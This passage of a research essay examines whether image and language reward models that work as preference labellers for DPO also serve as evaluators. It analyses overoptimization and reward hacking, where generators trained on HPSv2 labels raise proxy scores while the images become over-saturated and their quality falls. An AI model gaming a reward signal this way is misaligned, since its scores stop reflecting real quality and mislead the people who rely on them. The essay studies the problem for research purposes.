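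The study rejected CLIPScore and Perception Encoder as evaluators but used them as labellers in its last method, a calibrated ensemble called CaEN. CaEN replaces each reward model's score with the share of other candidates that a picture beats, averages these shares, and trains the generator to match the differences between them. This amplified biases that the reward models share, such as a preference for certain colours and lighting, so Yuan and colleagues gave CLIPScore and Perception Encoder more weight to offset them. GPT-4 scored the resulting FLUX.1 Fill system at 88.541, against 87.609 for the original Ensemble, but there is no run without the extra weights to show whether they helped.

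### Why labelling can be easier than evaluating

A reward model can work as a labeller but fail as an evaluator, because the difference it has to detect as an evaluator is much smaller. Labelling involves telling the best of 16 pictures from the worst for one prompt at a time, while evaluation involves detecting a small shift in a benchmark average.

Suppose that, among pictures for one prompt, a reward model's score and the picture's true quality are both normally distributed, measured in standard deviations, and have a correlation of 0.3. This reward model would be poor, picking the better of two random candidates about 60 percent of the time.

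As a labeller it does much better. The highest and lowest of 16 scores lie about 3.53 standard deviations apart on average, and the expected difference in quality is

$$0.3 \times 3.53 \approx 1.06.$$

The preferred picture is then better in about 78 percent of pairs. Over 600 pairs, the average quality gap of 1.06 would have a standard error of about 0.056, so the labels clearly favour better pictures on average.

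Now suppose that training makes the generator 0.05 standard deviations better, and that the score follows quality in the same way as before. The expected gain in score is $0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.015$. If the reward model scores 600 pictures from each generator, and the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{600} + \frac{1}{600}} \approx 0.058.$$

This reward model could label useful pairs and still fail its own oracle test, because the gain is about a quarter of the standard error. The better generator would get the lower average about 40 percent of the time. Measuring the gain reliably, at two standard errors, would take roughly 36,000 pictures from each generator.

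#### What pairing by prompt changes

The calculation so far does not account for some prompts getting higher scores than others. If the prompts' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the two generators fill in different images, the standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.129. Using the same images and prompts for both generators removes this variation and brings the standard error back to 0.058. The inpainting study uses the same benchmark images for every generator, so its published differences already exclude this variation.

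Pairing helps further if the two generators' pictures for the same prompt resemble each other, as they probably will when both start from the same noise. With a correlation $c$ between the two scores for a prompt, after allowing for how high that prompt scores on average, the standard error becomes

$$0.058\,\sqrt{1-c}.$$

At $c = 0.9$ the standard error is 0.018, still more than the expected gain. The gain reaches two standard errors only when $c$ is above about 0.98. A value that high is conceivable for FLUX.1 Fill, which the default training barely changed, but the study doesn't report whether its evaluations reused the same starting noise. Pairing also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

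#### Rare failures

A labeller can also produce useful training data by spotting bad pictures that are too rare to affect an average much. If 2 percent of a generator's pictures are badly botched, about 28 percent of prompts will have at least one botched picture among 16 candidates. A labeller that spots them will put them on the losing side of more than a quarter of its pairs. But a generator that learned to avoid every such failure would differ from the old one in only 2 percent of its pictures on the benchmark.

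Both mechanisms can hide a real gain, but neither makes an evaluator score the worse generator higher on average. They fit CLIPScore's small shortfalls with FLUX.1 Fill better than Perception Encoder's shortfall, which was five times the gap between its two reference points.

### When errors in a reward do no harm

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports the idea that a reward can be wrong quite often and still train a language model well. It deliberately corrupted the rewards used to train Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning. The model's best validation score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 0.540 before training to 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5 percent noise and 0.603 with 30 percent noise.

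These results come from one random seed per setting, so they don't show that noise helps, and the paper keeps that hypothesis separate. It derives a more modest result, that the expected contribution to the gradient keeps its direction as long as the noise level $p$ stays below one half. The simplest case shows why. If a reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(1-r) = p + (1-2p)\,r.$$

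The constant $p$ doesn't affect which outputs the training favours, and the factor $1-2p$ only weakens the signal. At 30 percent noise, 40 percent of the signal remains.

A similar calculation works for DPO at the start of training, when a pair with reversed labels pushes the generator as hard in the wrong direction as the correct pair would in the right one. If 22 percent of labels are wrong, as in the worked example, and the mistakes are unrelated to the content of the pictures, the average push is about 56 percent as strong as it would be with correct labels. But the mistakes of real reward models often depend on the content, as they would if a model favoured bright pictures, and more training data then only teaches the generator those mistakes more thoroughly.

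Shang and colleagues examine which individual reward errors matter in policy gradient training. They find that underrating a mediocre output is beneficial and that two other kinds of error are usually harmless. The first is a wrong reward that is still below the generator's average reward. If the average is 0.5 and a bad answer gets 0.4 instead of 0.1, training will generally still make that answer less likely. The second is a wrong reward for an output that the generator almost never produces. They prove that such errors have a negligible effect, but the conditions for this guarantee become exponentially stricter the longer training lasts.

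Their theorems assume a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. Some errors are also harmless when the reward model labels data for DPO by picking the best and worst of 16 candidates, because it can put the middle 14 in any order without changing the pair. When a reward model is used as an evaluator, every score enters the average, so any error can affect the result.

An experiment by Shang and colleagues shows that a cruder evaluator can be better for training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. The all-or-nothing reward is the cruder evaluator because it can't distinguish a response that meets one constraint from a response that meets neither. But when one constraint was much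 easier than the other at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In some other cases, the model learned both constraints quickly with half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

The theory also suggests a better way to predict whether a reward model will train well. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an error whenever a dispreferred answer outscores the preferred one. The harm-aware version of Shang and colleagues counts an example as correct if

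$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\},$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, the $y_k^-$ are the dispreferred ones, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward of the generator's own answers to prompt $x$. If the preferred answer gets 0.2, the dispreferred one 0.3 and the average answer 0.5, the ranking is wrong but the measure forgives it, because training would discourage both.

Harm-aware accuracy was tested by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. It usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

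## Does passing the test make a reward model a reliable evaluator?

HPSv2 has the best record of the nine reward models on the oracle test. It passes all four times by clear margins, and it always scores its own generator above the other trained generators. If passing made a reward model a reliable evaluator, HPSv2 should be the most reliable of the nine.

With BrushNet, however, HPSv2 is a poor guide to which labels worked best. On both benchmarks, GPT-4 gives its highest score to the BrushNet trained on pairs labelled by PickScore. HPSv2 gives that generator the lowest of its twelve scores on each benchmark, below the baseline and the random control. HPSv2 ranks the generator trained on its own labels first, while GPT-4 ranks that one eighth of ten on BrushBench and fifth on EditBench. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but it agreed with volunteers somewhat more often than HPSv2 did.

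### Agreement with GPT-4

The table below extends this comparison to all nine reward models. Each number is the rank correlation between a reward model's ordering of the ten trained generators and GPT-4's, calculated from the published scores. Identical orderings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. With only ten generators, unrelated orderings give a correlation below −0.33 or above 0.33 about a third of the time, so single entries mean little.

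| Reward model | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| HPSv3 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Aesthetic | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.93 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| HPSv2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
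| VQAScore | −0.04 | −0.22 | 0.87 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| CLIPScore | 0.09 | −0.44 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Perception Encoder | −0.54 | 0.09 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.05 |

The three reward models that fail the oracle test agree least with GPT-4 on average, which gives some support for using the test as a coarse filter. But the low agreement may have another explanation. GPT-4's scoring scheme gives limited weight to fit with the prompt, so reward models that measure only that would tend to disagree with it anyway.

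Among the six reward models that pass, doing better on the test doesn't correspond to closer agreement with GPT-4. HPSv2 agrees least of the six, and almost all of its disagreement on BrushBench comes from two BrushNet generators, one trained on pairs HPSv2 labelled and the other on pairs PickScore labelled. When those two are excluded, HPSv2's correlation with GPT-4 over the remaining eight generators rises from 0.07 to 0.81 on BrushBench and from 0.03 to 0.43 on EditBench.

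HPSv2 seems to judge ordinary pictures reasonably well. Its choices matched those of the inpainting study's volunteers slightly more often than PickScore's did. On ImageRewardDB, a collection of human preferences over generated images, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an accuracy of 65.7 percent for HPSv2 and 61.6 percent for PickScore. HPSv2 becomes less reliable when it judges a generator trained on its preferences.

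### More data, higher scores, worse pictures

Yuan and colleagues saw this most clearly when they increased the amount of preference data. They used HPSv2, PickScore and Ensemble as labellers and varied one quantity at a time. In candidate scaling, the generator produces more fillings per prompt, from which the labeller picks the best and the worst. In sample scaling, DPO trains on more pairs. They scored the results with Aesthetic, ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and GPT-4.

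As either quantity grew, the four public reward models, including HPSv2 itself, scored the HPSv2-trained generators higher, while scores from GPT-4, an outside judge, fell significantly in the later stages. HPSv2 would therefore have done better on an oracle test late in the run than on an early one.

More candidates can cause this because they make the selected pictures more extreme. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst grows from about 3.5 standard deviations with 16 candidates to about 5.0 with 100. A labeller that favours vivid colour will therefore pick a more vivid picture from 100 candidates than from 16. More training pairs only reinforce that preference in the generator.

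PickScore's generators improved more steadily in these experiments, but HPSv2's were trained at learning rates 10 to 100 times as high, so they probably moved further from where they started. PickScore might have had similar problems under stronger training.

HPSv2 causes the same problem outside inpainting. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each picture's reward with the rewards of other pictures for the same prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the pictures became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, which also passes all four oracle tests, the pictures drifted more slowly towards an unnatural dark style.

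*Pref-GRPO* blames very small differences in score. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two, pictures scoring 0.301 and 0.299 get the same values, +1 and −1, as pictures scoring 0.9 and 0.1. The generator then learns strongly from differences that may be meaningless. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits HPSv2's earlier collapse. DPO has the same weakness.

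Some reward models seem to resist reward hacking better than others. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced the reward model of that name, compared generators trained by reinforcement learning using ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 as rewards, and reported less hacking with HPSv3. HPSv3's developers ran this comparison themselves, so it is not independent. Still, all four reward models pass every oracle test in the inpainting study, so the test would not have revealed such a difference.

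### Proxy and gold rewards

Language model researchers call this pattern overoptimization. They distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that training is designed to raise, from the gold reward, which is the quality that the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training almost always raises the proxy reward, but the gold reward usually improves only at first and often declines afterwards.

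The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and defined its scores as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these pairs as proxies. They then optimised language models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

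Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had gone by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 16 answers gives $d \approx 1.35$ and choosing the best of 60,000 gives $d \approx 3.2$. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

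Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to each proxy and method, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The proxy reward, by contrast, eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

Suppose, for best-of-$n$, that $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and the proxy rises by one point for each unit of $d$.

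| $d$ | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.00 |

The oracle test uses only the middle column. The proxy would pass in every row, and by the widest margin in the row where the entire gain in quality has disappeared.

Random errors in the proxy can't produce this shape on their own. If the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

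$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold reward. With as much noise as signal, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that a gold reward that falls needs some other kind of error, or noise with a less convenient distribution. By the same reasoning, the late drop in GPT-4's scores for HPSv2's generators suggests a systematic bias that training can exploit. There are two differences to bear in mind: the inpainting study uses DPO, which Gao and colleagues didn't test, and GPT-4 is only an approximation to the gold reward.

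Stopping training early helps, but knowing when to stop requires seeing the gold curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on moving away from the starting model worked much like early stopping. It didn't improve the gold reward available at a given distance from that model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger proxies and more training data for the proxy did raise the gold reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping halts an image generator before it collapses without removing the cause.

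#### Can overoptimization replace accuracy as the yardstick?

HPSv2 agrees well with people but ranks trained generators poorly, which fits a wider finding. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the models trained with it. Models trained with similarly accurate reward models can perform quite differently.

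Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, therefore looked for benchmark designs that predict how badly a reward model will be overoptimized. They recommend pairs of answers that differ in correctness and as little else as possible, many comparisons across a wide range of good and bad answers, and answers from a variety of models. The oracle test has none of these properties. The picture a labeller prefers may differ from the rejected one mainly in brightness, each prompt has only one pair, and one generator produces all the pictures.

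Kim and colleagues also found that benchmark designs that correlated extremely highly with overoptimization predicted some kinds of later performance less well. They therefore advise treating this correlation as a useful tool rather than the end goal.

### The biases of HPSv2 and PickScore

Yuan and colleagues looked at pictures from the trained generators to find out what HPSv2 was rewarding. HPSv2 seemed to favour bright lighting, complex and detailed compositions, and vivid colours, whereas PickScore tended to favour dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Yuan and colleagues later had GPT-4 score these three attributes on BrushBench.

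| Generator | Labeller | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.221 | 82.979 | 81.267 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.180 | 80.922 | 78.513 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.545 | 75.019 | 70.641 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.617 | 74.547 | 70.978 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.412 | 74.057 | 70.496 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.124 | 73.512 | 69.824 |

The differences are large for BrushNet and about a tenth as large for FLUX.1 Fill. Qwen3-VL, the second outside judge, also rates HPSv2's generators above PickScore's on all three attributes. The comparison leaves out the untrained generators, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from HPSv2 pushing colours up and how much from PickScore pushing them down.

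The two reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. Yuan and colleagues sampled 1,000 preference pairs from HPDv2, on which HPSv2 was trained, and from Pick-a-Pic, on which PickScore was trained, and had GPT-4 score the pictures. In HPDv2, the winning pictures scored higher than the losing ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. So HPSv2 could learn from its training data that vivid pictures tend to win. The Pick-a-Pic figures explain why PickScore doesn't favour vivid pictures, but they would predict indifference to colour rather than a preference for muted pictures.

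#### Why the same bias helps one generator and hurts another

According to Yuan and colleagues, untrained BrushNet already makes vivid pictures, while untrained FLUX.1 Fill makes plain ones. Making the pictures more vivid therefore takes BrushNet past what people like but brings FLUX.1 Fill closer to it.

A toy calculation shows how the oracle test can miss this. Let $v$ be vividness, with the ideal at 0, and let quality be $-v^2$. FLUX.1 Fill starts at $v = -1$ and BrushNet at $v = 0.5$. HPSv2's score rises linearly with $v$, and training on its pairs adds 0.5 to each generator's $v$. FLUX.1 Fill moves to −0.5, which improves its quality from −1 to −0.25, while BrushNet moves to 1, which lowers its quality from −0.25 to −1. HPSv2's score rises by the same amount for both generators, so it passes both tests by the same margin.

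The toy model also predicts that the benefit to FLUX.1 Fill won't last. Another push of 0.5 would take it to the ideal, and any further push would make it worse. The over-saturated pictures in *Pref-GRPO* came from training FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image relative of FLUX.1 Fill, as one would expect if HPSv2 suits plain generators only for a while.

At the default settings, the real effects were milder than in this example. GPT-4 scored the BrushNet trained on HPSv2's labels about half a point above the baseline on both benchmarks, while training on PickScore's labels brought gains of 3.3 and 2.5 points. The bias seems to have kept BrushNet from making most of the improvement it could have made, and it got worse than the baseline only when training went further.

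### Agreement between biased evaluators

Checking one reward model against several others works poorly if they all make the same mistakes. On EditBench, HPSv2, HPSv3 and ImageReward all rank the HPSv2-trained BrushNet first of the ten and the PickScore-trained one last or second from last, while GPT-4 ranks the PickScore-trained one first. If the three reward models had agreed independently, that would be strong evidence against GPT-4's ranking, but they may agree only because they all score vivid pictures highly.

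HPSv2 and HPSv3 rank the BrushNet generators in especially similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on BrushBench and 0.95 on EditBench, far above either one's correlation with GPT-4. Several researchers worked on both reward models. A shared architecture is a less likely cause of the bias, since HPSv2 and PickScore both build on CLIP but are biased in opposite directions.

Yuan and colleagues base their argument for shared bias on how many times each labeller's generator ranks first or second under the six public reward models they kept. The table shows these counts beside GPT-4's rankings.

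| Labeller | BrushNet: top-two places | GPT-4's rank, BrushBench and EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill: top-two places | GPT-4's rank, BrushBench and EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 4 of 12 | 8 and 5 | 9 of 12 | 1 and 1 |
| PickScore | 4 of 12 | 1 and 1 | 1 of 12 | 4 and 8 |
| Ensemble | 11 of 12 | 2 and 2 | 7 of 12 | 2 and 6 |

With FLUX.1 Fill, the public reward models and GPT-4 both favour HPSv2's labels, so the count of 9 may reflect real quality. With BrushNet they disagree, but the count of 4 is weaker evidence of a shared bias than the paper suggests, because PickScore also gets 4, and each of the two labellers gets two of its four places from its own scores. The nearly identical orderings from HPSv2 and HPSv3 are better evidence of a shared bias.

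Human evaluation hasn't settled the disagreement over BrushNet, because the volunteers in the inpainting study never compared generators trained on HPSv2's labels with those trained on PickScore's. The conclusion that HPSv2 caused reward hacking with BrushNet is based on GPT-4's judgments and the researchers' own reading of the pictures.

### Ensemble as a remedy

Ensemble combines evaluators in the hope that their biases cancel. With BrushNet, it places in the top two 11 times, but the six evaluators that rank it there are all members of Ensemble. Its pairs contain the pictures these evaluators rank highest and lowest on average, so the count resembles a collection of oracle tests and is weak evidence of quality.

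GPT-4's scores are better evidence. Ensemble's generator doesn't beat the best single labeller's in any of the four default comparisons, but it is never more than 0.64 points behind. HPSv2's generator trails the best by 2.8 and 1.9 points with BrushNet, and PickScore's trails by 0.5 and 1.1 with FLUX.1 Fill. Ensemble is therefore a safer choice for someone who doesn't know in advance whether a generator is too vivid or too plain. In the scaling experiments, it had the best results across benchmarks, generators and evaluators.

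People also preferred its results in the blind user study. The 30 volunteers chose the final FLUX.1 Fill system over the untrained generator in 45 percent of cases, called a tie in 40 percent, and chose the untrained generator in 15 percent. For BrushNet, the figures were 40, 43 and 17 percent. Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance if the 100 pairs in each comparison count as independent. They show that training on Ensemble's pairs helped, but not that averaging was the reason, because the study didn't include generators trained on a single reward model's pairs.

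Averaging has a limit that more members can't overcome. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a bias common to all of them, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and an independent part with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The error of the average over $K$ reward models has variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{K}.$$

If the shared bias and each reward model's independent error both have a variance of 0.5, the total error variance is 1 for a single reward model, 0.56 for an average of nine and 0.505 for an average of a hundred. Averaging more reward models doesn't reduce the 0.5 that comes from the shared bias. Averaging ranks instead of scores gives much the same result, since a picture that every reward model overrates will also have a high average rank.

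GPT-4's attribute scores suggest that Ensemble inherits some of HPSv2's preferences. For BrushNet, they place it about three-quarters of the way from PickScore to HPSv2 on composition and colour, and slightly further on brightness. For FLUX.1 Fill, it is near the middle, which matches Yuan and colleagues' description of it as falling squarely between the two.

In their longer paper, Yuan and colleagues conclude that Ensemble still suffers from reward hacking. They compared it with CaPO, the win-probability method from *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*. For FLUX.1 Fill, eight of the nine public reward models scored the system trained with Ensemble higher, while GPT-4 scored the one trained with CaPO higher, by 88.499 points to 87.609. This is weak evidence, because retraining alone may shift GPT-4's average by that much, and both systems score well above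 the untrained generator. But HPSv2 showed the same pattern with BrushNet. Averaging can offset a bias toward vivid pictures only to the extent that other models in the ensemble have the opposite bias, and PickScore is the only labeller whose BrushNet generator HPSv2 scores below the baseline.

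## What do comparable tests of language reward models show?

Several experiments on language models come close to the oracle test, though they were designed for other purposes. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained generators with DPO and scored their outputs with reward models trained on the same preference datasets. They were comparing ways of producing text from a trained generator, but their results also show whether DPO raised the reward models' scores.

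### When both models learn from the same labels

Berdoz and colleagues set aside 10 percent of each dataset for evaluation. They trained a reward model on all the remaining preference pairs and used DPO to train a generator on a tenth of them. The reward model then scored the generator's answers to the evaluation prompts. For two of the six datasets, Skywork and Nectar, they used prompts from AlpacaEval and reward models that others had trained on those datasets.

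The four generators were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion. The main comparison used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). DPO raised the reward model's score in all 24 combinations of dataset and generator.

| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Gain in its score after DPO, across four generators |
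|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.2% | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 85.6% | 0.91 to 1.04 |
| Argilla | 92.3% | 0.67 to 0.98 |
| Skywork | not reported | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| Nectar | not reported | 0.68 to 0.95 |

The first four reward models were trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a score gap can be converted into a probability. A gap of 0.95 means the higher-scoring answer should win about 72 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.05 means about 51 percent. The gains on HH-RLHF are therefore tiny. The experiment has no random control and the table of scores has no error bars, so any one of the gains could be due to chance.

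Unlike in an oracle test, the reward model here didn't write the labels, so it doesn't agree with all of them. The reward model for HH-RLHF agrees with about 70 percent of labels on new pairs. By the earlier calculation for wrong labels, the push towards answers it scores highly is about 40 percent as strong as it would be with its own labels. The figure for Argilla is 85 percent. Both figures may be too low, because agreement is probably higher on pairs the reward model had already seen.

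In this respect, the text experiment is harder to pass than an oracle test, yet every generator passed. Gains were also larger with more accurate reward models. But clear, consistent labels are easier for both the reward model and the generator to learn, so the pattern doesn't show that accuracy itself caused the gains.

#### The same data with stronger training

The 24 runs used low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original network unchanged. Berdoz and colleagues also trained all the weights of two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. DPO raised the score in all 12 of these cases too, and the 3-billion model's gains can be compared directly with those from the adapter runs.

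| Dataset | Gain with adapters | Gain with all weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.06 | 2.07 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| Argilla | 0.89 | 2.05 |
| Skywork | 0.52 | 3.57 |
| Nectar | 0.73 | 1.74 |

On HH-RLHF, the gain ranged from almost nothing to more than two points depending on the training method, with the same starting generator, preference data and reward model. The training method alone can therefore cause a near-failure. This makes weak training a more plausible explanation for CLIPScore's small shortfalls with FLUX.1 Fill, but it doesn't prove that stronger training would have removed them.

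Greedy decoding can also hide what a generator has learned. Suppose DPO lowers the probability of token A from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises that of token B from 0.20 to 0.30. Greedy decoding still picks A. Alignment-aware decoding (AAD), proposed by Berdoz and colleagues, picks the token whose probability has risen by the largest factor, which here is B. To avoid choosing nonsense, AAD considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top one.

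With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with adapters on Skywork, greedy decoding scored 0.52 higher than the starting generator and AAD scored 5.78 higher. On HH-RLHF, the gains were 0.06 and 0.92. So training had shifted the model's probabilities towards what the reward model scores highly, but most of that shift didn't show up in the greedy answers. AAD would amplify a flaw learned in training in the same way, so its higher scores aren't by themselves evidence of better answers.

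#### When further DPO lowers the score

The consistent gains depended on the labels. In a further experiment, Berdoz and colleagues had a DPO-trained generator write its own training pairs, always marking the AAD answer as preferred and an ordinary sampled answer as dispreferred, without comparing the two.

After one round of DPO on such pairs, greedy answers beat those of the original DPO-trained generator in 52 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on dataset and starting point. After a second round, the share fell to 49.9 percent on UltraFeedback and 38.4 percent on Argilla. With AAD, the second-round generator won only 14.9 percent of comparisons on Argilla. DPO can evidently lower the score an evaluator gives when the labels no longer match what that evaluator rewards.

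### The same reward model as guide and evaluator

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use a reward model to steer text generation without changing the generator's weights. In their main experiments, the same reward model also scores the finished answers, as in an oracle test.

They use two steering methods. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) appends each of the ten most probable next tokens to the text so far, has the reward model score each version, and picks a token by combining that score with the token's probability. Controlled Decoding trains a second network to predict from an unfinished answer what reward the finished answer will get. It is more like the oracle test than ARGS is, because in both the reward model scores training examples, a network learns from those scores, and the reward model then scores new answers to new prompts.

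The reward model Skywork-Llama scored answers guided by ARGS higher than unguided ones, but scored those guided by Controlled Decoding lower. On HH-RLHF prompts, it gave Llama3-8B-Instruct's unguided answers an average of −0.24 and the ARGS answers 1.87. With Controlled Decoding, the score dropped even under weak guidance and fell further as the guidance grew stronger. When Wang and colleagues tried another reward model, UltraRM, the score rose by at most 0.06, and doubling the training data didn't help.

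They blame Controlled Decoding, and suggest that the second network may not have generalised to unfamiliar prompts. If so, this would violate the third premise behind the oracle test, that gains carry over from training prompts to the benchmark. Skywork-Llama could raise its own score through ARGS, so inaccuracy isn't a good explanation for its failure.

#### Same ranking, different result

Another experiment closely resembles the earlier invented example, in which two reward models choose the same pairs but only one passes. Wang and colleagues used Controlled Decoding with Qwen3-8B on SHP, a dataset of Reddit-style prompts, and changed only the spacing of the rewards. The Skywork-Qwen reward model scored every result on its original scale.

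| Reward used for guidance | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.95 |
| Original scores | 3.10 |
| Scores standardised for each prompt | 2.65 |
| Scores reshaped with a soft threshold | 3.37 |

Standardising rescales the scores for each prompt, as GRPO does. The soft threshold pushes scores well above a certain level towards a fixed maximum and scores well below it towards zero. Neither change alters the order of the answers to a prompt, so the original reward and the two altered versions would be equally accurate on preference pairs. Yet the generator guided by the standardised version ended with a lower score than it started with.

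The soft-threshold method is also relevant to the stronger reading of the oracle test, under which a reward model should score its own generator above all others. In all six comparisons, guiding with reshaped scores produced a higher original score than guiding with the original scores.

Doubling the scores had the same effect in the earlier three-output example. Wang and colleagues explain that exaggerated rewards do more to counteract tendencies the user dislikes in the original generator.

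They prove that, when rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum $B$, the best reward for this purpose gives $B$ to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold is the average value that the guided generator achieves. Supplying a reward model's scores is therefore usually not the best way to maximise those scores, even when they are exactly right.

#### A second reward model as evaluator

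When a reward model guides the writing of a text, its high scores for that text may reflect only its own quirks. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the guidance by ARGS, the guiding model's score rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40 percent. They therefore also had one reward model guide the text and another score it.

| Guide | Evaluator | Method | Original scores as guide | Reshaped scores as guide |
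|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | ARGS | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | Controlled Decoding | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | ARGS | −4.58 | −4.52 |

Reshaping kept its advantage when the evaluator changed, which an oracle test could not have shown. But the comparison leaves out unguided text, so it doesn't show whether guidance by one reward model raised the other's score at all.

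The evaluators often disagreed when they ranked ten answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen ordered 40.3 percent of the answer pairs differently and ranked the same answer first for only 19.7 percent of the prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama ordered 31.0 percent of the pairs differently and ranked the same answer first for 35.7 percent of the prompts. Random rankings would order 50 percent of the pairs differently and have the same top answer for 10 percent of the prompts.

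Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger disagreement explains why reshaping gained only 0.06 in the last row of the table, compared with 0.31 in the row above. That may be right, but the two gains come from different steering methods and from reward models with different scales.

### Bias towards related models

A second evaluator is less useful if it shares the first one's tendencies. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether one source of shared tendencies is the language model a reward model is built from. They had reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank the answers of eight language models to 977 prompts.

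Some of the eight models probably write better answers than others, so a high rank alone would not show bias. Malik and colleagues compared the ranks that different reward models gave the same answers. Reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's answers higher than reward models based on the other two families did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant.

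Training data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. Tulu's preference data included answers from one Tulu model, and the developers had used the same data to train another Tulu model with DPO.

In an oracle test, family resemblance between the evaluator and the generators should matter little, because the trained and untrained generators come from the same model family and any bonus for the resemblance largely cancels. Shared preference data are more of a problem, because only the trained generator has learned from them and every label comes from the evaluator itself.

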